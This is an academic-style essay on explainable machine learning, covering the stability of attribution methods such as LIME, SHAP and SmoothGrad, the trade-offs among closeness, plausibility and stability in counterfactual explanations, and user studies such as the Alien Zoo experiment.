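Suppose a bank uses the tree, and the first check is whether an applicant has been in their job for three years. If they have, the tree decides by income alone. If not, it decides by savings alone. Two applicants have the same good savings and income, but one has been in their job for 2.99 years and the other for 3.01. The tree approves both.

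If each attribution falls wholly on the feature that decided the case, the scores for savings and income are (1, 0) for the first applicant and (0, 1) for the second. The ratio is

‖(1, 0) − (0, 1)‖ / |2.99 − 3.01| = √2 / 0.02 ≈ 71

With inputs of 2.999 and 3.001 it would be about 707, and it grows without limit as the inputs approach 3 from opposite sides. Yet both attributions are correct, because changing the first applicant's income would not affect the decision, and neither would changing the second applicant's savings. Giving both applicants the same attribution would be wrong for at least one of them.

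These attributions do leave out the three-year check itself. An explanation that included it would still differ between the two applicants, but a reader could see why. Abrupt changes between explanations may therefore be a sign that each explanation omits the condition under which it holds.

Ghorbani and colleagues interpret their own results similarly. The gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, so they attribute the difference between the maps to the network rather than the explanation method. On this view, the remedy is a model with less curvature, which is also part of the argument for robust training.

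### Whether the model or the method is unstable

Some explanation methods add instability of their own. LIME, for example, makes random deletions, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore distinguish continuity, which concerns similar inputs, from consistency, which concerns repeated runs. The local Lipschitz estimate, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, does not always separate the two. If two runs differ by 0.1 through chance alone and the inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio is 100.

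The simplest way to isolate this randomness is to run the method again without changing the input or the model. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) generate ten explanations of each prediction and measure how strongly they correlate. They use a version of SHAP that tries 100 combinations of features per explanation. One of their datasets has 39 features, which allow about 550 billion combinations, so some disagreement between runs is unsurprising.

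Running a method repeatedly on the same input cannot detect whether it gives very different explanations for similar inputs. For images, LIME scores whole patches of the picture, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute its sensitivity to small changes to these patches. If a slight change to the picture moves the patch boundaries, the scores may change sharply, even if LIME always gives the same scores for an unchanged picture.

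One way to test for this kind of instability is to explain a model whose correct explanation is known to be constant, such as a linear model. In an example with two features, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied between neighbouring inputs for a small neural network. This suggests that the network caused much of the variation. It is weak evidence about images, though, because they have thousands of pixels.

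When a model's correct explanation is unknown, the experimenter can change features at each of the two inputs and check which changes affect the output. In the bank example, the tree responds to savings at 2.99 years and to income at 3.01, which matches the attributions, so the instability comes from the model. If the tree had responded the same way at both inputs, the instability would have come from the explanation method.

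Such a check would help interpret some of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's results. They measured the instability of LIME and SHAP on random forests, which contain many thresholds because they average the outputs of many decision trees. The local Lipschitz estimate does not show how much of that instability came from the thresholds and how much from LIME and SHAP themselves.

Sampling seems to account for part of the difference between types of method. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that methods that alter the input are less consistent in practice than gradient-based ones, although the two are equivalent on average over unlimited samples.

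### What smoothing gains and what it hides

SmoothGrad, a common remedy for unstable gradient maps, averages the gradients at many copies of the input with random noise added. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that this limits how much the explanation can change relative to a change in the input, and that the same limit holds for a variant of LIME. The limit is proportional to the model's largest gradient and inversely proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the noise, so doubling σ halves the limit.

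The limit does not depend on the number of features, even though attacks get stronger as features are added. However, the same σ moves a large image much further than a small one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so noise with standard deviation σ typically moves it by about 388σ. The average may then describe how the network treats noisy images that differ substantially from the original.

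Smoothing attributions can hide information about a model, such as the bank's decision tree. Suppose someone adds noise with a standard deviation of half a year to the length of employment and averages the resulting attributions.

| Time in job | Original scores (savings, income) | Smoothed scores (savings, income) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.99 years | (1, 0) | (0.51, 0.49) |
| 3.01 years | (0, 1) | (0.49, 0.51) |

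The ratio for this pair falls from 71 to about 1.1. The smoothed scores fairly summarize how the tree treats people employed for about three years, but they give income almost half the weight for an applicant whose income the tree never checked. They also hide the three-year threshold, which may be the model's oddest feature and the one an auditor would most like to find.

Smoothing can therefore make an explanation more or less correct, depending on which changes the explanation is supposed to describe, as with infidelity. If people want to know about this applicant, smoothing makes the explanation worse. Averaging repeated runs on the same input doesn't have this problem, because it removes only the method's randomness. When repeated runs give different explanations, it makes sense to try averaging them before smoothing over neighbouring inputs.

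*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju et al., 2020) explains a model with a simpler one, such as a set of rules, chosen to stay as close as possible to the original under the worst of a set of shifts in the data. The paper reports that this makes explanations substantially more stable without reducing their fidelity on the original data. Stability and correctness therefore need not conflict on average. But few applicants are within a week of a threshold, so an explanation could be wrong about all of them and still have high average fidelity.

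### Stability as evidence about the world

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether explanations should be stable when the model isn't, and suggest that it depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise in an image. Someone who wants to learn about the phenomenon behind the data needs the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be even more stable than the model.

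*Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) develops this into a philosophical argument. Scientists have long treated a result as better evidence of something real if it survives changes in method and small errors in the data. Hancox-Li argues that the same applies to explanations of models, so stability matters to the extent that people want to learn about real patterns in the world.

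He gives three reasons to worry about explanations that change abruptly. Measurements have limited precision, so an error too small to affect the prediction could still change the explanation. People also normally expect a model to process neighbouring inputs in similar ways, so abrupt changes cast doubt on whether the explanations describe the model. And similar events in the world usually have similar explanations, except in a few chaotic systems.

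The worry about measurement applies to the bank because the two applicants' employment differs by only about a week. A small clerical error could therefore change the stated reason for approval from savings to income. The explanation would still be correct for the data the tree received, but it would not show that the causes of loan repayment change after exactly three years in a job.

His worry about whether the explanations describe the model is less convincing because it assumes that models treat neighbouring inputs alike. Ghorbani and colleagues' results call that assumption into question. Their gradients describe the network's local sensitivity exactly, yet still change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. Instability is a reason to check whether an explanation is correct, but it does not show that the explanation is wrong.

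Hancox-Li disagrees with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola about debugging. He accepts that an unstable explanation can help a developer check that the model's calculations work as expected. But developers also use explanations to decide which data to collect or which features to add, and for this they need patterns that exist outside the model.

Hancox-Li's notion of robustness is also broader than explanation stability, because it requires different models with similar predictions to have similar explanations. He cites an analysis of data on criminal reoffending, in which many models were almost equally accurate. Those that gave less importance to criminal history gave more to race, and vice versa. An organisation could pick whichever model had the most acceptable explanation, which he calls a moral hazard. Stability across similar inputs would not prevent this, because each model could be linear,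 with perfectly stable attributions, and the organisation could still choose between their explanations.

### Whether people understand stable explanations better

Zhou and colleagues claim that slowly varying explanations are easier to understand, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* states that people expect neighbouring inputs to have similar important factors. Both claims are plausible, but neither work tests its claim on people. Few if any experiments seem to vary only the stability of explanations and then measure how well people understand the model.

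The closest studies don't directly test whether giving similar inputs similar explanations helps people understand a model. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) reports a small study of whether explanations and their consistency over time affected people's trust in a learning system, not their understanding of it. Stradiotti and colleagues measured human alignment by having people rate how closely 1,050 explanations of a model that predicts whether a football shot will be a goal matched the explanations they would have given themselves. They also describe an earlier dataset, PASTA, in which people rated explanations for robustness and other qualities, but these ratings don't measure what people could predict about the model.

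People may not notice instability. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) reports an experiment in which people estimated ages from photographs with help from a model's predictions. Participants rated random explanations 4.71 out of 7, not far below the 5.37 for good ones, and most called the explanations reasonable even when they obviously did not focus on faces. If people accept a random explanation when they see it by itself, they are unlikely to realise that a nearly identical photograph would have produced a different one. Instability might matter more to someone who compares many explanations, as people do when they write ExSum rules.

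*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested whether people could predict a model's decisions from attributions with different levels of correctness. More correct attributions did not necessarily lead to better predictions. Correctness is more directly related to this task than stability is, so researchers cannot assume that more stable explanations would help.

The claim is also difficult to test. For a given model and kind of attribution, the perfectly correct explanations are either stable or not, and an experimenter cannot change that. A smoother model would have more stable explanations, but it would also be easier to predict, so any improvement might have nothing to do with the explanations.

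An experiment could instead keep the model the same and compare explanations with equally large errors. One group might see attributions that always overstate income's contribution by the same amount, while another sees errors of the same average size that vary at random from case to case. The constant error would make the explanations more stable, and people would probably find a pattern in them sooner. But part of that pattern would be false, and repetition might make people more confident in it. To tell whether people understood the model or just found the explanations easy to follow, the experiment would have to test their predictions on new cases and ask how sure they were.

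## How closeness, plausibility and stability trade off in counterfactuals

A bank rejects two loan applicants with almost the same finances. One learns that a small rise in income would have been enough, and the other that they would need a large rise and several other changes. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, use this example to argue that unstable counterfactuals are unfair, because people act on them. They propose giving people plausible counterfactuals instead of the closest ones. The closest counterfactuals may also be adversarial examples.

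### Why the closest counterfactual can be an adversarial example

The standard objective for counterfactuals is to find an input near the original that gets the target prediction. An attacker looks for the same kind of input. When Wachter and colleagues proposed the objective, they called adversarial examples "counterfactuals by another name".

The way a search measures distance largely determines which of the two it finds. Suppose two different changes to a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph would each make a classifier detect glasses on a face. The first changes each of the photograph's 150,528 colour values by 2, which nobody would notice. The second draws glasses by changing the values in a 50-by-50-pixel patch by 100.

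| Change | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance | Numbers altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number by 2 | 301,056 | 776 | 150,528 |
| A patch by 100 | 750,000 | 8,660 | 7,500 |

The invisible change is much closer to the original by the first two measures, so a search that uses either of them will rank it above the glasses. The glasses are closer only by the count of altered numbers. Counting doesn't solve the problem in general, though, because a typo can alter a single letter.

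*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues argued that adversarial examples differ because they come from distance measures that favour many tiny changes, and because they lie outside the "possible world", meaning that they don't resemble anything in the data. Browne and Swift replied in 2020 that neither criterion works, and that the distinction depends on whether the change affects features people understand.

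*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a different criterion, from Freiesleben, by which an adversarial example is a counterfactual that the model gets wrong. The restaurant review with the misspelling "resturant" is adversarial because it is still positive but the model now classifies it as negative. Changing "best" to "worst" makes the review actually negative, so that edit is not adversarial. The criterion works better for reviews than for loans, where nobody knows whether a hypothetical applicant would have repaid. Altmeyer and colleagues instead treat a changed input as adversarial if no feature has moved by more than a small limit.

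Another objection to the "possible world" criterion is that researchers have found adversarial examples among realistic inputs. An image generator can produce an ordinary-looking cat that a classifier labels as a dog. The criterion would accept this picture as a counterfactual for "dog" because it resembles real data, but a reader would learn nothing from it about what makes the classifier label images as dogs.

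One answer is to require that the changed input resemble real examples of the target class, not just real data in general. This would rule out the cat that the classifier labels a dog. But a measure of resemblance that reliably rejects such cats is in effect a second classifier, and it has to be right where the first one is wrong.

### Keeping the search among realistic inputs

Artelt and colleagues impose plausibility with a constraint. They look for the x′ that minimises

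d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′ and p(x′ | y′) ≥ δ

where p estimates how densely real examples of the target class y′ occur around x′, and δ is the lowest density they accept. They approximate p with a mixture of bell-shaped curves. For several simple types of model, standard solvers can then find the answer efficiently.

Other methods restrict the search to training examples, as Kuhl and colleagues did, or to the outputs of a generative model. REVISE (2019) searches the internal coordinates of an autoencoder that has learned to reproduce the training data, so its counterfactuals can only be as realistic as the autoencoder's outputs.

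For a fixed model, a plausibility constraint only removes candidate counterfactuals, so the nearest one left is at least as far away as before. Suppose a bank's model would approve an applicant at £45,000 a year, but few approved applicants with a similar profile earn less than £52,000. With a density constraint, the counterfactual might be £52,000, which is a more typical target but £7,000 higher than the model requires.

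The constraint can also make the search much harder. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results, most of which concern yes-or-no features. The contrast is clearest for the perceptron, a model that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. To flip its prediction with the fewest changes, one can rank the features by how far each would move the total, then change them in that order until the total crosses the threshold. This is quick even with thousands of features.

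With a plausibility check, the problem becomes NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The ranking no longer helps, because changing the top two features together may give an implausible input, and so may each combination after that. This result assumes the worst case, in which the check is a neural network. For neural networks, finding the closest counterfactual is NP-complete even without a check.

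Even nearly optimal counterfactuals can be hard to find. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a value of the standard objective within even an exponentially large factor of the best one for small neural networks, sets of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models with yes-or-no features.

These results describe the worst case. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice, and that leading solvers for one large family of them have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Most people who compute counterfactuals still use quick approximate searches, so the counterfactual a user receives is often not the closest one, whether or not plausibility is required, and how much farther away it is remains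 unknown.

Plausibility can also conflict with correctness. Altmeyer and colleagues note that a method can produce plausible counterfactuals for a model that is highly vulnerable to implausible ones. Each counterfactual would change the model's prediction as intended, so none would be false, but together they would make the model look better than it is. To avoid this, an earlier method called ECCCo searches for counterfactuals that fit what the model has learned about the target class, even if that makes them look odd.

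### Stability when the input changes

Artelt and colleagues measure instability by adding random noise to an input, computing a counterfactual for both the original and the noisy input, and taking the average distance between the two counterfactuals.

For a linear classifier, they derive the result exactly. The closest counterfactual is the nearest point on the boundary between the classes. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of d features. Any movement straight towards or away from the boundary makes no difference, because the search leads back to the same point on it. Movement in the other d − 1 directions carries over in full, so the average squared distance between the counterfactuals is

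d − 1

Artelt and colleagues call this a curse of dimensionality because instability grows with the number of features. But the same noise also moves the input, by an average squared distance of d. With 40 features, the average squared distance is 40 for the input and 39 for the counterfactual. A measure that divides one change by the other, like the local Lipschitz estimate for attributions, would not show this instability.

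A straight boundary therefore can't explain why the bank's two applicants get different advice. If the boundary bends, an applicant may be about equally far from two parts of it, and could reach one by earning more and the other by paying off debt. A tiny difference between applicants then determines which part is nearer, and so which advice each gets.

Artelt and colleagues ran experiments on three small datasets with three simple classifiers: softmax regression, a decision tree, and GLVQ, which compares an input with a few typical examples of each class. The table gives the median distance between the counterfactual of the original input and the counterfactual of the noisy input.

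| Dataset | Classifier | Closest | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Softmax regression | 10.16 | 1.87 |
| Wine | Decision tree | 9.25 | 2.42 |
| Wine | GLVQ | 9.95 | 1.74 |
| Breast cancer | Softmax regression | 24.04 | 22.48 |
| Breast cancer | Decision tree | 24.05 | 23.11 |
| Breast cancer | GLVQ | 23.34 | 21.42 |
| Handwritten digits | Softmax regression | 53.71 | 48.78 |
| Handwritten digits | Decision tree | 56.56 | 49.40 |
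| Handwritten digits | GLVQ | 57.66 | 49.46 |

When Artelt and colleagues added noise to the inputs, plausible counterfactuals changed less than the closest ones in all nine cases. The reduction was 74% to 83% for the wine data, but only 4% to 8% for breast cancer and 9% to 14% for digits. Plausible counterfactuals also changed less than the closest ones when the researchers blanked out up to half of the features.

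A likely reason is that the density constraint sends different inputs to the same few dense regions. In the extreme case, a method could give every rejected applicant the same typical approved applicant as their counterfactual. That would be perfectly stable and plausible, but it would ignore the applicant's own situation, much as a constant attribution ignores the input. A gain in stability is therefore hard to judge without knowing how much closeness was lost, and the comparison measures only stability. It also leaves out neural networks, whose boundaries can be far more irregular.

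### Staying successful after retraining

A bank may retrain its model while an applicant spends a year raising their income to £45,000. The closest counterfactual lies right at the boundary, so if the new model requires £46,000, the bank will refuse them again. Stability under retraining is different from the stability in the table, where the model stayed fixed and the input changed.

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney state the requirement as a stricter version of the usual problem. They choose a set of models that the current one might plausibly become, then look for the smallest change that gets the target prediction from all of them. If the bank expects its threshold to end up between £43,000 and £48,000, the applicant needs to reach £48,000, which is £3,000 above the current threshold.

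Marzari and colleagues proved in 2024 that this problem is NP-hard for neural networks with the common ReLU activation. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney extend the result to groups of such networks, and their January 2026 overview lists no result for any other type of classifier. These proofs concern the difficulty of finding counterfactuals that would survive retraining. Experiments are needed to measure how often ordinary counterfactuals fail, which must depend on how much the new data or training procedure changes the model.

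Plausible counterfactuals may last longer. The £52,000 target would survive any of the thresholds above, because the density constraint happened to leave a margin. But a margin in income helps only if the new model still relies mainly on income. Vidal and Ferry stress that many models can be about equally accurate while relying on different features, so retraining might produce one that gives more weight to debt. Artelt and colleagues did not retrain their classifiers, so the 2021 comparison can't show whether plausible counterfactuals survive retraining better.

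### Training the model on its own counterfactuals

To get plausible counterfactuals, Altmeyer and colleagues (January 2026) change the model, while Zaher and colleagues (January 2026) keep the model and change the distance measure.

In counterfactual training, the procedure repeatedly computes counterfactuals for the model as it currently stands and uses them to correct it. It draws some training examples, picks a random target class for each, and alters the examples step by step until the model assigns them to that class. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

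classification loss + λ₁ · [ s(x′, y′) − s(x⁺, y′) ] + λ₂ · adversarial loss + λ₃ · size penalty

Here s is the model's raw score for the target class y′, x′ is a finished counterfactual, and x⁺ is a real example of that class. If the model gives a strange-looking counterfactual a score of 9 for "approved" and a real approved applicant a score of 6, the bracket equals 3. Training then lowers the counterfactual's score and raises the real applicant's. Once the counterfactuals look like real examples, the two effects roughly cancel. The size penalty keeps the scores from growing without limit.

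The adversarial loss reuses the unfinished counterfactuals. As each example is altered towards the target class, Altmeyer and colleagues save the last version in which no feature has moved by more than a small amount. They use this version as an adversarial example and train the model to keep giving it the original label. The procedure can also protect features that people cannot change, such as age, by not penalising counterfactuals for being unrealistic in those features. Training then has to make the counterfactuals plausible through the other features.

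Altmeyer and colleagues compared ordinary neural networks with counterfactually trained ones on nine datasets, using ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals. They measured implausibility both as the average distance from a counterfactual to real examples of the target class and as the difference between the distribution of counterfactuals and that of the real examples. They also measured how far counterfactuals had to move when some features were protected. The table shows percentage reductions, so negative numbers are increases. "Unclear" marks effects whose 99% confidence interval includes zero.

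| Dataset | Distance to real examples | Difference in distribution | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters (synthetic) | 26.3 | 51.3 | 16.4 |
| Circles (synthetic) | 58.9 | 93.8 | 43.0 |
| Moons (synthetic) | 19.6 | 8.0 (unclear) | 5.2 |
| Overlapping clusters (synthetic) | −1.9 (unclear) | −27.7 (unclear) | 40.9 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.2 (unclear) | 34.4 | 4.0 (unclear) |
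| California housing | 10.7 | 63.1 | 44.2 |
| Credit card default | 10.1 | 50.4 | −18.2 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7 | 24.8 | 66.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6.4 | −70.3 (unclear) | −35.1 |

Plausibility improved clearly on seven datasets by the first measure and on six by the second. The largest gains were on the synthetic circles data, while on three of the four real tabular datasets the first measure improved by only about 10%. On MNIST, the second measure has a standard error of 218 percentage points, which is too large to show whether plausibility improved.

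The last column shows that plausibility and closeness can improve together when the model is free to change. On five of the seven datasets where counterfactuals became closer to real examples, their distance from the original inputs also fell. With a fixed model, adding a plausibility constraint could never reduce that distance. However, the distance rose on the credit card and MNIST data. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that small adversarial changes could easily flip the ordinary MNIST network's predictions, and that training removed this vulnerability.

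Some of the gains in plausibility came with a lower success rate. Without protected features, the success rate fell from 99% to 68% on the Adult data and from 100% to 72% on the credit card data. On the circles data, it rose from 51% to 100%. The plausibility measures cover only successful counterfactuals, so if the failures were the harder cases, the improvement on the Adult and credit card data may look larger than it was. Altmeyer and colleagues expect longer searches to recover some of the failures.

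The effect on model robustness is clearer. Under two standard attacks on the real datasets, the accuracy of some ordinary networks fell almost to zero, while the counterfactually trained ones held up well. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it dropped substantially. Feature protection also failed only on that dataset, where the model's measured sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71.

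Altmeyer and colleagues then removed parts of the objective. Using only the adversarial loss, which amounts to a form of adversarial training, brought counterfactuals closer to real examples on most datasets. Using only the comparison between counterfactuals and real examples made the networks more robust without training them on attacks. The full objective gave the most robust networks, though not always the most plausible counterfactuals.

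In *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, a bachelor's thesis from the same university, Appachi Senthilkumar (2024) found that ordinary adversarial training made counterfactuals for MNIST more plausible both at the class boundary and well beyond it, but those for California housing more plausible only at the boundary. These results fit the view that robust models bring the properties together, but suggest that the effect depends on the kind of data. Small changes to pixels rarely alter what a picture shows, but a small change to a house's location or size may matter, so it is less clear that a model of house prices should ignore it.

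### Borrowing a robust model's sense of distance

A hospital or bank may be unable to retrain its model, or may need to explain the one it has already used. Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, the method of Zaher and colleagues, explains a standard image classifier without retraining it, and measures distance with a separate, adversarially trained network. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points on a curved surface, such as a flight route over the globe. Here the surface is the set of images a generator can produce.

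The cost of moving a picture slightly in a direction v is

Σ over layers k of (1/N_k) · ‖J_k v‖²

where J_k v is the resulting change in the robust network's activations at layer k, and N_k is the number of activations in that layer. Dividing by N_k keeps large layers from dominating. A path is a row of pictures x₀, x₁, …, x_T that starts at the original, and its energy is

E = ½ · Σ over steps i, layers k of (T/N_k) · ‖h_k(x_{i+1}) − h_k(x_i)‖²

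with h_k(x) for the activations at layer k. Squaring the changes discourages sudden jumps. One jump of size 10 contributes 100, while ten steps of size 1 contribute 10 in total.

In the first phase, the method picks a real picture of the target class, such as a dog when the original is a cat, and creates a path of intermediate pictures between the two. It then adjusts the intermediate pictures for 200 rounds to lower the energy, keeping both ends fixed. This produces a smooth transition from the original cat to the chosen dog.

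The second phase turns the far end of the path into a counterfactual. For 300 rounds, the method minimises E + λ · (classification loss at the end of the path), and the end can now move. Lowering the energy E pulls the end back towards the cat, while the classification loss keeps it classified as a dog. Every 50 rounds, λ increases fivefold. The method also checks whether any earlier picture on the path is already classified as a dog. If so, it makes the one nearest to the original the new end and fills in the shortened path with new intermediate pictures.

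The search starts from a real dog because a search that starts from the cat and stops as soon as the prediction changes tends to find an adversarial picture before it reaches a dog.

Zaher and colleagues compared the method with four others that search the same generator, using images of animal faces, human faces and plant leaves. The table shows the results for animal faces. The realism and closeness scores use robust networks, and lower is better. The margin is positive if a counterfactual is nearer to real pictures of the target class than to other pictures, as measured by a robust network not used in the search.

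| Method | Realism | Closeness | Margin | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE (pixel distance) | 50.1 | 0.67 | −0.48 | 98% |
| Gradient search, no distance | 46.7 | 0.79 | −0.14 | 92% |
| Curved search, pixel distance | 37.8 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 96% |
| Curved search, classifier's own features | 28.3 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 94% |
| Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics | 9.1 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 95% |

REVISE succeeds most often but has the worst margin. Its counterfactuals change the prediction while staying closer to other classes than to the target, as one would expect of adversarial examples. It also has the smallest straight-line pixel distance of the five methods, at 0.73 compared with 1.14 for the new method. Comparing the methods on success and pixel distance alone would therefore favor REVISE, even though its images resemble the target least.

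The new method has an advantage on scores that use robust networks, because it minimises a similar quantity. It also leads on the standard realism and closeness scores, though by smaller margins for realism. Zaher and colleagues did not ask people to judge the pictures, so it is still an assumption that the distance matches human perception.

They also show how the properties trade off within the method by holding λ constant instead of raising it. The realism and closeness scores below come from standard networks and cover only counterfactuals that succeeded under every setting.

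| Weight λ on the prediction | Realism (lower is better) | Closeness (lower is better) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 11.8 | 0.05 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 9.1 | 0.25 | 68% |
| 1 | 7.8 | 0.42 | 81% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 0.51 | 87% |
| Rising from 0.0001 | 8.4 | 0.21 | 95% |

With a constant weight, every gain in realism and success reduces closeness. Raising the weight gradually achieves a higher success rate than any constant weight, and produces images closer to the original than most constant weights do. So part of the apparent conflict comes from the search method, and a better search can reduce it.

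The counterfactuals depended only modestly on the choice of starting picture. With 15 different starting pictures per original, the counterfactuals differed from one another 21% to 31% as much as two random pictures of the target class do. This test measures consistency between runs, and the paper does not test whether two similar originals get similar counterfactuals. Generating one counterfactual took 3.4 minutes on a high-end GPU, compared with 1.6 minutes for the plain gradient search.

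It is less clear why the method works. Zaher and colleagues write that their distance makes moves in adversarial directions count as large, but the formula seems to make them small. A robust network hardly responds to faint patterns, so J_k v is small when v is such a pattern, and moving along v adds little distance. In the earlier example with two features, a distance based on the robust weights (1, 0) would not count changes in x₂, so the "closest" counterfactual for the standard model would change only x₂.

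The distance does reflect any visible change in content, which explains why the paths are smooth. The generator and the real dog picture at the start may be largely responsible for excluding adversarial pictures. One could test this by running the full method with a standard network's features instead of the robust ones. Zaher and colleagues compare the two kinds of features only by eye, on paths between fixed pictures.

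Another experiment is relevant to whether to change the model or the distance. Applying the plain gradient search to a robust classifier instead of a standard one improved the realism score from 39.7 to 16.6 (lower is better), without any special distance. The new method reached 9.4 with a standard classifier. It also explains the classifier in use, which is usually the one people want to understand. However, a standard classifier may respond strongly to patterns nobody can see, and this method is designed not to show them. Its counterfactuals are true of the classifier but leave out a weakness that an auditor would want to know about.

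### When a counterfactual should be distant or unnatural

Zhou and colleagues allow that a close or natural counterfactual would explain some models badly. One example is a classifier that labels any sentence of more than 20 words as "long". Deleting the word "very" from a 21-word sentence changes the label, and no counterfactual could be closer or more natural. But a reader would probably conclude that the label depends on the word "very". A five-word sentence on another subject shares almost nothing with the original, but it makes the difference in length obvious. Because the subject has also changed, the reader may need to see two or three short sentences to rule it out as the cause.

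The other is a classifier that fails on typos, such as "resturant" in the restaurant review. A search restricted to natural text would exclude the misspelling and return the edit from "best" to "worst". That edit also changes the classifier's output, and would leave the developer thinking that the classifier classifies reviews much as people do.

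## Which counterfactuals people learn from

Zhou and colleagues' argument for closeness and plausibility depends on guesses about how people read counterfactuals. The two properties can conflict when the model is fixed, so it matters which of them helps people more, but few researchers have tested this. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey that found that only about 7% of counterfactual methods had user tests of specific properties.

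### What makes an alternative plausible to people

Kuhl and colleagues review several meanings that psychologists give to plausibility, none of which is nearness to training data. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called an event plausible if it was easy to imagine. For the philosopher David Lewis, plausible alternatives come from worlds that differ as little as possible from the actual one, and later experiments found that people judge an alternative more plausible the more it resembles what happened. Other researchers equate plausibility with likelihood, or with how well a scenario fits what a person already knows.

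Some alternatives also come to mind more readily than others. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) describes a story in which a woman picks one of two sealed envelopes and can win chocolates by solving the multiplication problem inside within 30 seconds. She gets the harder problem and fails. When people imagine how things could have turned out differently, they tend to change her choice of envelope, which she controlled, rather than the time limit. People also tend to replace exceptional events with normal ones.

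A dataset doesn't contain this information. Two changed versions of a loan application, one with a smaller loan and the other with an older applicant, might be equally typical under a density estimate, but the applicant could much more easily imagine having asked for less money. A typical training example can also be implausible in Lewis's sense, because it can differ from the applicant in every respect.

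Delaney and colleagues doubt that similarity matters so much. They write that psychologists have not commonly equated similarity with plausibility, and mean something closer to fit with prior knowledge. On that view, a counterfactual that resembles the training data could be plausible to people, provided they already know roughly what the data look like. *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*, a review, combines the two ideas, holding that a counterfactual should make the fewest independent changes to the facts and also cohere with what came before.

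People may also measure distance differently from a computer. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 people's preferred counterfactuals matched the closest ones in only 63.81% of cases. The researchers suggest that users and designers may disagree about how much effort a change takes.

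Prior knowledge limits what people can imagine. *How people think about the truth of hypothetical impossibilities* gives the example "If houses were made of spaghetti, their engines would not be noisy". This seems false, but so does the opposite, because nothing people know connects houses with engines. Kuhl and colleagues chose a game about feeding aliens, where people had similarly little relevant knowledge.

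### The Alien Zoo experiment

Kuhl and colleagues expected plausible counterfactuals to help people learn from a model, because repeatedly seeing training examples might give them a more accurate idea of the data. To test this, they recruited 100 novices through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

Each player started with ten aliens and chose a meal of up to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree predicted a growth factor between 0 and 2 for that meal, and the game multiplied the number of aliens by that factor but never let it fall below two. After every second round, players saw their last two meals and alternatives that would have worked better. The game lasted 12 rounds, and the ten best players won a bonus.

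Half the players received the closest counterfactuals, which could be any meal. The other half received computationally plausible ones, which had to be meals in the tree's training data. Neither group knew the rule behind the data. More leaves of plant 2 made the pack grow faster, but only if the meal also had one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5.

Kuhl and colleagues excluded 26 people who had rushed, failed attention checks or given repetitive answers. This left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

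Contrary to expectation, the closest group did better. The gap between the groups changed significantly over the rounds (F(11, 792) = 2.119, p = .017), but the effect was small, accounting for roughly 3% of the otherwise unexplained variation (partial η² = 0.029). The groups' packs differed significantly only in the last two rounds, by 0.693 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.101 in round 12. Over the whole game, the difference between the groups was not significant (p = .112).

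The evidence for round 11 is weaker than it looks. The paper gives t = 4.040 and p = .012 for that round, and t = 2.530 and p < .001 for round 12. The t values must be swapped, because with the same degrees of freedom a larger t gives a smaller p. Kuhl and colleagues report correcting for multiple comparisons, but t = 2.530 gives p = .012 without any correction. Correcting for 12 rounds would raise it to about .14, while the difference in round 12 would remain significant.

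The players' answers after the game showed no significant differences. The first two rows of the table show how many of the five plants players classified correctly. Guessing would give 2.5 on average. The other rows show average agreement with statements about the feedback, and higher numbers mean more agreement.

| Measure | Closest | Plausible | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant plants | 2.85 | 3.21 | .255 |
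| Identifying irrelevant plants | 3.13 | 3.18 | .643 |
| Feedback helped to grow the pack | 3.70 | 3.64 | .968 |
| Feedback was usable | 3.78 | 3.61 | .513 |
| Feedback would help others | 3.75 | 3.65 | .631 |
| Understood the feedback | 3.98 | 4.12 | .200 |

Players in both groups also made their choices faster as the game went on, by similar amounts.

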